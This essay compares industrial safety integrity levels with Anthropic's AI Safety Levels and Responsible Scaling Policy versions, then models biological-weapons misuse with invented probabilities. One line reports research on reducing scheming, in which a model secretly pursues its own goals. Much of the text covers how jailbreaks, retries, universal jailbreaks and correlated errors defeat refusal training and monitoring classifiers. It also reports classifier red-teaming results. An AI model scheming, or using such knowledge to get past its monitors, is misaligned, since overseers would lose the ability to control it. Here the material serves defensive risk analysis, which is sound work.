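Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also grades its safety measures in numbered levels. An *AI Safety Level* (ASL) is a set of measures for training and releasing AI models safely. The levels come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks such as someone using a model to make biological weapons. As with SILs, a higher number means stricter requirements, but Anthropic assigns the levels differently.

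Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to organise its requirements around AI Safety Levels, so it offers the closest comparison with IEC 61508.

### From a capability threshold to a required standard

Each ASL in version 2.2 has a *deployment standard*, which deals with misuse by customers and staff, and a *security standard*, which deals with theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

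A *capability threshold* is an ability that makes stricter measures necessary. Version 2.2 defines four:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 deployment and security (expected, but undefined) |
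| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

When this version took effect on 14 May 2025, ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models. It included training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse automatically, and security that would stop most opportunistic thieves.

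Anthropic had to run comprehensive tests whenever a model became notably more capable. A fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, triggered the tests, as did six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, because that training could hide dangerous abilities, and to allow for the resources of a realistic attacker.

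If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Process engineers similarly refuse to credit a safeguard until someone has shown that it is independent.

### What ASL-3 demanded

The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to identify how someone could misuse the model catastrophically and to build several layers of defence against that misuse. Anthropic also had to monitor the system, fix any breach promptly, vet users who received a version with fewer safeguards, and meet these requirements for models that ran on other companies' platforms.

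The main test was *red-teaming*, in which experts attack the system to find its weaknesses. It had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe.

The security standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten of the most capable non-state groups. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security work.

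The only change in version 2.2 was to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A LOPA team might also leave out a cause because it is rare, but it would normally have to estimate how rare.

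In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) dates the first use of ASL-3 safeguards to the same month, May 2025. The policy's history page, by Anthropic (2026), includes the plans for these safeguards from October 2024. They describe four layers against misuse:

- Access controls match the safeguards to the type of user.
- Fast classifiers check requests and answers in real time.
- Slower classifiers examine the conversations in more depth afterwards.
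- A response team detects and fixes jailbreaks.

These layers resemble the columns of a LOPA table, but they are not independent. The response team in the fourth layer learns of new jailbreaks from the slower classifiers in the third layer or from outsiders who report them for a reward, so it may never hear of a jailbreak that those classifiers miss. The plan also uses findings from the later layers to update the fast classifiers, which improves them but creates another dependency. An engineer would have to account for these dependencies before multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

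### Version 3.0 and the policy now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and completely rewrote the earlier policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, largely regardless of what competitors did. The company now argued that this could make the world less safe. If it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

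Anthropic's two other reasons were that its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND has defined a security level meant to stop the most capable states, and describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

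The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

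According to an appendix, Anthropic still uses the term ASL for the measures that protect its existing models, and it commits to keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. For future models, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps this appendix. Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated AI research twice since February and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

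In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

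### The two schemes item by item

| | SIL | ASL in version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the level | One safety function | A set of deployment or security measures | Existing measures only |
| What triggers it | A gap between the expected and the tolerable frequency | A model's capability | No new levels, though capability still triggers planned measures |
| Tolerable frequency | Set by the company or its regulator | None | None |
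| Failure target | A PFDavg or PFH | None | None |
| Division of credit | A risk reduction factor for each independent layer | Several layers, with no factor for each | Several layers, with no factor for each |
| Who verifies | Independent assessors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with outside review in some cases |
| If the measures fall short | Add a safeguard or change the design | Temporary measures, withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | Report the gap, and delay in certain competitive situations |

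There has been confusion in both schemes about what a level applies to. Engineers speak loosely of a "SIL 3 plant", and the first version of Anthropic's policy used ASLs for models as well as safeguards. The company restricted the term to safeguards in October 2024, partly because a single model may need stricter measures for one capability than for another. Under version 2.2, for example, a model that could automate a junior researcher's work but could not help with weapons would need ASL-3 security without ASL-3 deployment measures.

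### A gap in risk or a level of capability

Engineers derive a SIL by comparing how often the hazardous event would happen without safeguards with how often the company tolerates it. A capability threshold is a rough substitute for the first frequency. A model that helps people with basic training to make weapons increases the number who might attempt an attack, which is like an increase in the demand rate. Version 2.2 has no equivalent of the second frequency. The stated aim is "acceptable" risk, but there is no figure for it, so nobody can calculate how much risk reduction the safeguards must provide.

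Suppose two models cross the CBRN-3 threshold. Without safeguards, one would make attacks three times as frequent and the other 30 times. To keep attacks equally rare, the second model's safeguards would have to fail a tenth as often, a difference of one SIL. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, however, requires ASL-3 for both models.

Protection outside the company also affects how reliable Anthropic's safeguards need to be. If laboratories that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders more carefully, the safeguards could fail more often without increasing the frequency of attacks. Version 2.2 considers outside protection only in general terms. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences against weapons to improve enough to offset the risk, and it set no threshold for cyberattacks, partly because defenders might benefit from the same capabilities.

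ASL-3 is therefore more like the tables of development techniques in IEC 61508 than like the range of failure probabilities for a SIL. Both prescribe effort where reliability is hard to measure, as with the expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security. However, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive in October 2024 by specifying the result and leaving the methods open. Ladkin wanted something similar for software, but also wanted developers to prove they had achieved the result. Proof is difficult when the required result is only that attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently.

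Anthropic came close to dividing credit among safeguards in a footnote on red-teaming. It did not specify a pass mark for red-teaming because a principled one would depend on how well monitoring worked and how quickly staff could respond to jailbreaks. LOPA uses the same reasoning, since the target for one layer depends on what the others achieve. The policy also allows a trade-off between layers for trusted users, who could have a version with fewer safeguards if vetting, access controls and monitoring provided equivalent assurance. Anthropic would need an estimate for each layer to calculate these trade-offs, and the policy contains none.

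The numbers in version 3.4 describe capability. The threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress, probably because of automation, reaches twice the fastest sustained rate over at least three generations of models. The policy has no comparable figure for how often a classifier may miss a dangerous request. It requires classifiers at least as robust as the company's first set, without stating how robust that set was.

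### Who checks the work

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards met the standard. They asked for feedback from inside and outside the company and informed the board. The safeguards also needed re-approval at least once a year. In the process industry, by contrast, IEC 61511 requires an independent assessment before start-up.

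Version 3.4 adds some outside checks. External experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

A third party also reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That makes it more like an audit than a functional safety assessment. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without finding out whether the safeguards worked.

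Outside evaluators embedded in the company may be better placed to find out. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. HSE's reviewers had no comparable access when they assessed the 15 LOPA studies of fuel tanks. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on whether they can examine the safeguards themselves and publish what they find.

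### A potential analogue without an industry standard

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes ASLs and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as a "potential analogue" of SILs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar scheme, in which safeguards depend on whether a model's capability is "High" or "Critical".

The main difference they identify is that SILs are usually based on industry standards, whereas AI developers set their own levels under voluntary commitments. They recommend standards for the individual hazards that the levels cover, much as ISO 26262 gives car manufacturers a common definition of ASILs. A common standard would at least prevent two companies from using the same label for different amounts of protection.

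Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs, and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as AI models. They also note that multiplying probability by severity fails for an existential catastrophe, because the severity would seem to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would be too high. They propose using the ALARP principle instead, which weighs the cost of each further risk reduction against its benefit. Setting a tolerable frequency would also avoid the multiplication, but someone would have to state a figure above zero for an existential catastrophe.

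OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, used training to reduce *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. In tests, the rate fell from over 10% to under 1%. An engineer could credit this as a tenfold risk reduction only after showing that the tests represented real use.

### Twelve frameworks scored on risk tolerance

By 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

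| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest overall) | 34% |
| Median overall | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere on each criterion | 54% |
| Median for analysing and evaluating risk | 17% |
| Every company, for defining its risk tolerance | Below 25% |

The companies scored low on risk tolerance because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The evaluators wanted each company to state the highest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity. They then wanted it to pair each level of danger with a required level of protection, and to use a risk model to show that this protection keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. This is close to how a SIL is derived.

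The scores depend on the evaluators' judgement, and measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. The evaluators, from SaferAI, chose criteria that favour the approach they recommend, so a company that rejects numerical tolerances will score badly. Stelling and colleagues add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the finding that no company states a clear tolerance depends little on how the criteria are weighted.

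Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce. A California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. It is unclear what counts as a violation, but a regulator could more easily show that a company had exceeded a stated failure rate than that its risk was not "acceptable".

### Does the science support such numbers?

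Anthropic's main reply is that "the science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers" about these risks. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

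Anthropic has dropped some numerical requirements from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version required a sixfold safety margin in effective compute between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic removed the margin in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large it needed to be, and it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a margin.

This is a good reason not to claim a measured failure probability, but a weaker reason not to state a tolerable frequency. A tolerable frequency expresses how much risk a company or society will accept, which no experiment can determine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small". A process engineer would have to put a number on "very small" before choosing safeguards.

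In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had proposed a way to use such a number. A risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Anthropic's objection applies less to this proposal, because an uncertain estimate can still show whether a capability threshold is far too high or too low.

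A published number could still mislead. The LOPA study that put a tank overflow at once in 300 million years had a target and a calculation, but its result was not credible. An AI developer with a target of one catastrophe in a million years could similarly choose assumptions that make its estimate meet the target. If the developer stated those assumptions, outsiders could challenge them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Process companies have a similar reason to prefer an optimistic LOPA.

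Williams and Freund at first criticized version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own policies in response. However, the old commitment allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. On balance, they prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would probably not keep.

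They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and they welcome the risk reports, although the company still largely judges its own progress. They suggest stronger commitments, such as minimum staffing for Anthropic's safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic could adopt both without being able to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

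## Misuse of a frontier model for biological weapons: a trial allocation among training, monitoring and access controls

Process engineers start an allocation from one hazardous event. For an AI developer, suppose the event is that someone gets enough help from a *frontier model* (one of the most capable AI models) to make a biological weapon. This excludes harm that a model might initiate on its own.

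Three kinds of safeguard could prevent the event. Access controls determine who can use the model and on what terms. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Monitoring classifiers, which are additional AI systems, check conversations and block dangerous ones.

### An allocation with invented numbers

No developer has published the figures that this calculation needs, so all the numbers in this allocation are invented. Suppose that 10 people or groups make a serious attempt each year, and that society tolerates 0.01 successes a year, or one in 100 years. The required risk reduction factor is 10 ÷ 0.01, or 1,000. The developer could divide it as follows:

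| Safeguard | Failure probability (invented) | Attempts per year that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 0.1 | 1 |
| Trained refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring classifiers | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The allocation just meets the target, and no single safeguard has to be very reliable. Refusal fails too often to qualify for any SIL, and the classifiers only need a failure probability in the SIL 1 range.

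The calculation assumes that an attempt succeeds whenever all three safeguards fail. This is pessimistic, because making such a weapon is difficult even with good advice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the processes involved as knowledge-intensive and prone to failure. An analyst could include that difficulty as a conditional modifier, but would need evidence for the probability used.

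### A weakness shared by refusal and the classifiers

Now suppose that 5% of attempts use a method that defeats both refusal and the classifiers. The other 95% face independent safeguards, as before. The expected number of successes per year is

10 × 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.06

This is six times the target. The shared method accounts for 84% of the successes, much as a beta factor dominates the result for two identical valves. Making the classifiers ten times as reliable against all other methods would reduce the total only to 0.051.

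Attackers adapt to what the company does, unlike factors such as sand and maintenance, which determine the shared fraction for valves. If a method that works became widely known, its share of attempts could rise from 5% to nearly 100%, resulting in about one success a year.

### Retries and deliberate attackers

A pressure surge tests a shutdown valve once, but somebody who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. If each try has an independent probability p of getting past a safeguard, the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

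1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.02, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries is 64%. An attacker also has to get past refusal, so the probability for each try falls to 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, and the probability over 50 tries falls to 39%. The table shows the same allocation under different assumptions.

| Assumption (all invented) | Successes per year | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| One try per attempt, independent safeguards | 0.01 | 1 |
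| 5% of attempts defeat refusal and classifiers together | 0.06 | 6 |
| 50 independent tries per attempt | 0.4 | 40 |
| Every attempt uses the shared method | 1 | 100 |

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an identical request may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula implies.

According to Anthropic, most of the risk comes from help with long processes that require repeated interactions. If an attacker needed eight answers and had to get past the classifiers separately for each, 50 tries per answer would yield all eight only 2.7% of the time, assuming no other safeguards. But an attacker who found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a field, would get all eight. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and does not try to block every isolated fact.

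A company can limit retries by banning accounts. If an attacker gets only five tries, the probability of getting past the classifiers falls from 64% to about 10%. This works only if the attacker cannot easily open another account, so the classifiers' contribution depends partly on the access controls.

An incident in 2017 shows why engineers cannot treat an attacker as one more source of random failure. Intruders planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers use three redundant channels, which protect well against a random hardware fault but offer little protection against somebody who can change the software that all three run. The intrusion was discovered after the controllers shut the plant down. The owner could not have used years of data on how often such controllers break down to estimate how likely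 the attack was or whether it would succeed.

The same gap exists between safety cases and security cases, the arguments engineers make about each. Feakins and colleagues point out that the two have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to integrate them, but a case about biological misuse has to cover both safety and security.

### A probability per attempt or a rate per hour?

Harmless messages are not demands, so checking traffic around the clock doesn't put the classifiers in continuous mode, with a target failure rate per hour. In the trial allocation, one serious attempt a year gets past the access controls, which is on the boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode. If each of 50 tries counts as a demand, the classifiers are clearly in high-demand mode.

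The SIL would depend on which scale is used. A tolerable frequency of 0.01 per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range on the hourly scale. A risk reduction factor of 1,000 is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 on the scale for probability of failure on demand.

An hourly rate suits outages. If the classifiers were down for one day a year and attempts were spread evenly, the outage would add 10/365 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0014 successes. A week would add almost 0.01, about the whole yearly allowance. The developer would therefore need targets for how often the classifiers stop working and how quickly staff notice, as a railway does for a signalling channel.

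An hourly failure rate is misleading for attacks that classifiers miss while working normally. When a machine's guard breaks in high-demand mode, the next demand soon follows, so more frequent demands hardly change the accident rate. But classifiers that miss 2% of attacks will miss twice as many if attacks double. The developer should probably set a failure probability per attempt, with a stated number of attempts, and a separate limit on outages.

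### Access controls that remove a safeguard

The trial allocation credits access controls with stopping nine attempts in ten. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures instead use them to let some legitimate researchers get information they need that the classifiers would otherwise block. The company exempts organisations from certain blocks after checking their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. It continues to monitor them and can turn the blocks back on.

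This kind of access control adds no protection against misuse by ordinary users, and for vetted users it replaces part of the classifiers' protection. A LOPA table would need a row for each route. The numbers below are again invented and assume that one attempt in 100 goes through vetting.

| Route | Attempts per year | Vetting fails | Refusal fails | Classifiers fail | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
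| Ordinary account | 9.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.099 |
| Exempted account | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Total | 10 | | | | 0.104 |

The total is ten times the target, although no safeguard has become less reliable. To meet the target, the classifiers would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 1,000 from ordinary accounts. Checking the identity of ordinary users as well, with a failure probability of 0.1, would reduce the total only to about 0.015.

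The other measures in the ASL-3 report, such as searches of public forums and black markets, help Anthropic find jailbreaks and reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks. They do not stop the first person who uses a jailbreak, so they should not get a separate column for that attempt.

Anthropic believes its safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, but neither the report nor the policy behind it gives a failure probability for any layer.

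### How well real classifiers perform

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden conversations. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype by obtaining answers to ten dangerous questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to release it in that form.

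The researchers then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it using jailbreaks excluded from its training. The model refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Trained refusal failed on 86% of the attempts, compared with 50% in the trial allocation, partly because the test used jailbreaks, which are designed to defeat refusal. Refusal and the classifiers both failed on fewer than 5% of attempts. This joint figure is more useful than a separate failure rate for each, because it already includes any dependence between the two safeguards. If it applied to real attempts, the trial allocation would give up to 10 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05 successes a year, which is five times the target. But nobody knows how closely the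 test resembles what real attackers would do.

One apparent success against the prototype resulted from a flaw in how the company had deployed the classifier. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the whole installation as well as the classifier. Similarly, the high-level switch at Buncefield could work, but a missing padlock allowed it to be left disabled.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four systems. Testers now had eight target questions, and an attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

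| System | Tries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

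The final system clearly takes much less compute to run, but the evidence that it is also safer than its predecessor is weaker. If it were only as good as the two classifiers in sequence, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 tries. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance would have been 12%. The questions and rewards also changed between tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

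One in 198,000 would understate the classifiers' failure probability, because most of the tries were failed experiments on the way to an attack, and somebody who copies a finished jailbreak needs only one try. At 50 tries per attempt, that rate gives a failure probability of about 0.00025, 80 times lower than the invented 0.02. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find.

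The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions when the two classifiers were used in sequence. Expert testers outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A process engineer would have to decide which group the people behind the ten annual attempts resemble before crediting the classifiers with any risk reduction.

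### Two classifiers in sequence

The final system first checks every exchange with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger, separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores for those exchanges.

The larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so a dangerous exchange gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the probe fails to pass on 1% of dangerous exchanges and the combined check misses 2% of the rest. About 3% get through, whereas multiplying the two figures would suggest 0.02%. For these misses, the stages form a chain, like an interlocking and a radio block centre on a railway, rather than two layers. The main purpose of the arrangement is to save computing power. It also means the probe can be set to flag exchanges readily,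 because a flag alone does not block anyone.

Combining the two scores has a safety benefit. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors correlated less with a separate classifier's errors than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other. The probe and one classifier together also stopped more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute. This supports using different technologies, even though all of these systems learned from similar data. Lower correlation does not make the errors independent, so the developer should measure how often both safeguards miss the same attack.

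### Language models that make the same mistakes

A monitor based on another company's model may be less independent than a developer hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

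Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and design. The two best models on the market may therefore share more errors than a buyer would expect.

The 60% figure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it cannot be used as a beta factor. Two monitors that miss the same attack always agree, because both have called a dangerous request harmless. The safety calculation requires the probability that the second monitor misses an attack the first has missed, and a developer would have to run both monitors on the same attacks to measure it.

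Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

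The similarity measure is zero for models that agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

They also asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a reason for caution about monitors from the same family as the model they guard, as in Anthropic's final system, where the larger classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to detect dangerous exchanges, and both studies used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so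 the problem could be smaller or larger in practice.

Identity checks are probably the most independent of the three safeguards in the trial allocation, because they do not rely on a language model to interpret requests. This independence makes it a more serious weakness that Anthropic's access controls do not add a layer for ordinary users.

### Training methods that share failure modes

The training column may contain several methods, and their combined risk reduction depends on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

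They then checked seven methods for making models behave as intended against seven conditions in which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail under the same five conditions. One of these, in which a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations, could cause six of the seven methods to fail.

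The comparison is based on the two researchers' reasoning rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. It also leaves out monitoring, and several of the conditions concern models with goals of their own. Still, it shows that a developer should not give each training method a separate failure probability and multiply the probabilities. In a more direct example that Goel and colleagues mention, researchers had proposed *unlearning*, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but a later study found that the two work in a similar way. A developer that credited both with reducing risk might be counting one safeguard twice.

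### Measuring the effort an attack takes

The closest published proposal to a misuse calculation for the whole system is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which uses hours of effort instead of failures per demand. It describes a hypothetical developer that must show that its model keeps risk below a stated threshold. A *safety case* sets out the argument and evidence that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes safety cases for misuse, to show that the risk is tolerably low.

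The hypothetical developer first asks experts for a representative set of dangerous requests. Skilled testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester takes. Because constant bans would interrupt this test, a separate team tests how hard it is to get a new account after a ban. The developer then adds the time lost to bans to the testers' times.

Next, the developer estimates how many people make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Safeguards lengthen the time needed:

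time with safeguards = time without safeguards + time spent evading them

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year make an attempt, and that without safeguards anyone who persists for three months succeeds. If 30% persist that long, there are three successes a year. With safeguards that take another six months to evade, only those who persist for nine months succeed. If 2% do, there are 0.2 successes a year, and the risk reduction factor is 15. If 10% do, the same safeguards give a factor of only 3.

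This approach handles retries better than the trial allocation, because the testers can try as often as they like and the result includes all their attempts. It also avoids multiplying the failure probabilities of refusal and classifiers, because the testers attack both together. Experts still have to estimate the number of attempts and how persistent people are.

Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, which would be wrong if one person published a universal jailbreak. They therefore simulate a case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still need time to do the work. A developer that keeps testing and corrects any problem within one month would act in time. The calculation includes how long a fault goes uncorrected, as it does for two railway channels.

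The researchers call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and describe the one-month limit as arbitrary. It would not work for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most AI safety cases begin once the model exists. Engineers would also expect evidence about earlier decisions, such as whether the developer could have limited the model's knowledge of weapons during training.

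### Pairing risk indicators with required controls

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn a tolerable level of risk into requirements for safeguards. The framework, from SaferAI, pairs a *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, with a *key control indicator*, such as how many conversations per month get past the safeguards. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold, or the developer has to pause.

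In a fictional example about cyberattacks, a developer whose model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The tolerable risk, the model's capability and the strength of the controls are related, so fixing any two determines the third. The risk reduction factor expresses the same relationship but uses the frequency of attempts instead of capability.

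The framework also lets a developer divide the total tolerable risk among different dangers, much as a railway supplier divides a tolerable hazard rate among functions. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the total, as the US aviation authority does for catastrophic aircraft failures, but want developers to state their own figure until regulators do. Such a figure would supply the tolerable frequency that Anthropic's policy lacks.

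The pairing is hard to carry out. The researchers acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks quantitatively is still difficult with current methods, and they would rely on expert surveys for many of the estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature. The trial allocation assumes 10 serious attempts a year. If the correct figure were 100, the required risk reduction factor would be 10,000, and no test of the classifiers could reveal the mistake.

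## Retesting the classifiers that guard Claude against weapons misuse

A weak classifier, like a seized valve, can go unnoticed in normal operation, so Anthropic tests its classifiers by attacking them. For years it relied mainly on human attackers, many of them in *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. In 2026 the company also built Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that runs on Claude and can complete a test in a day or two.

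### The bounties and Anvil

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. It would measure success with a report on whether the internal findings were more substantial overall. Anthropic expected that it might one day face attackers, including states, more sophisticated than anyone it could recruit through a bounty.

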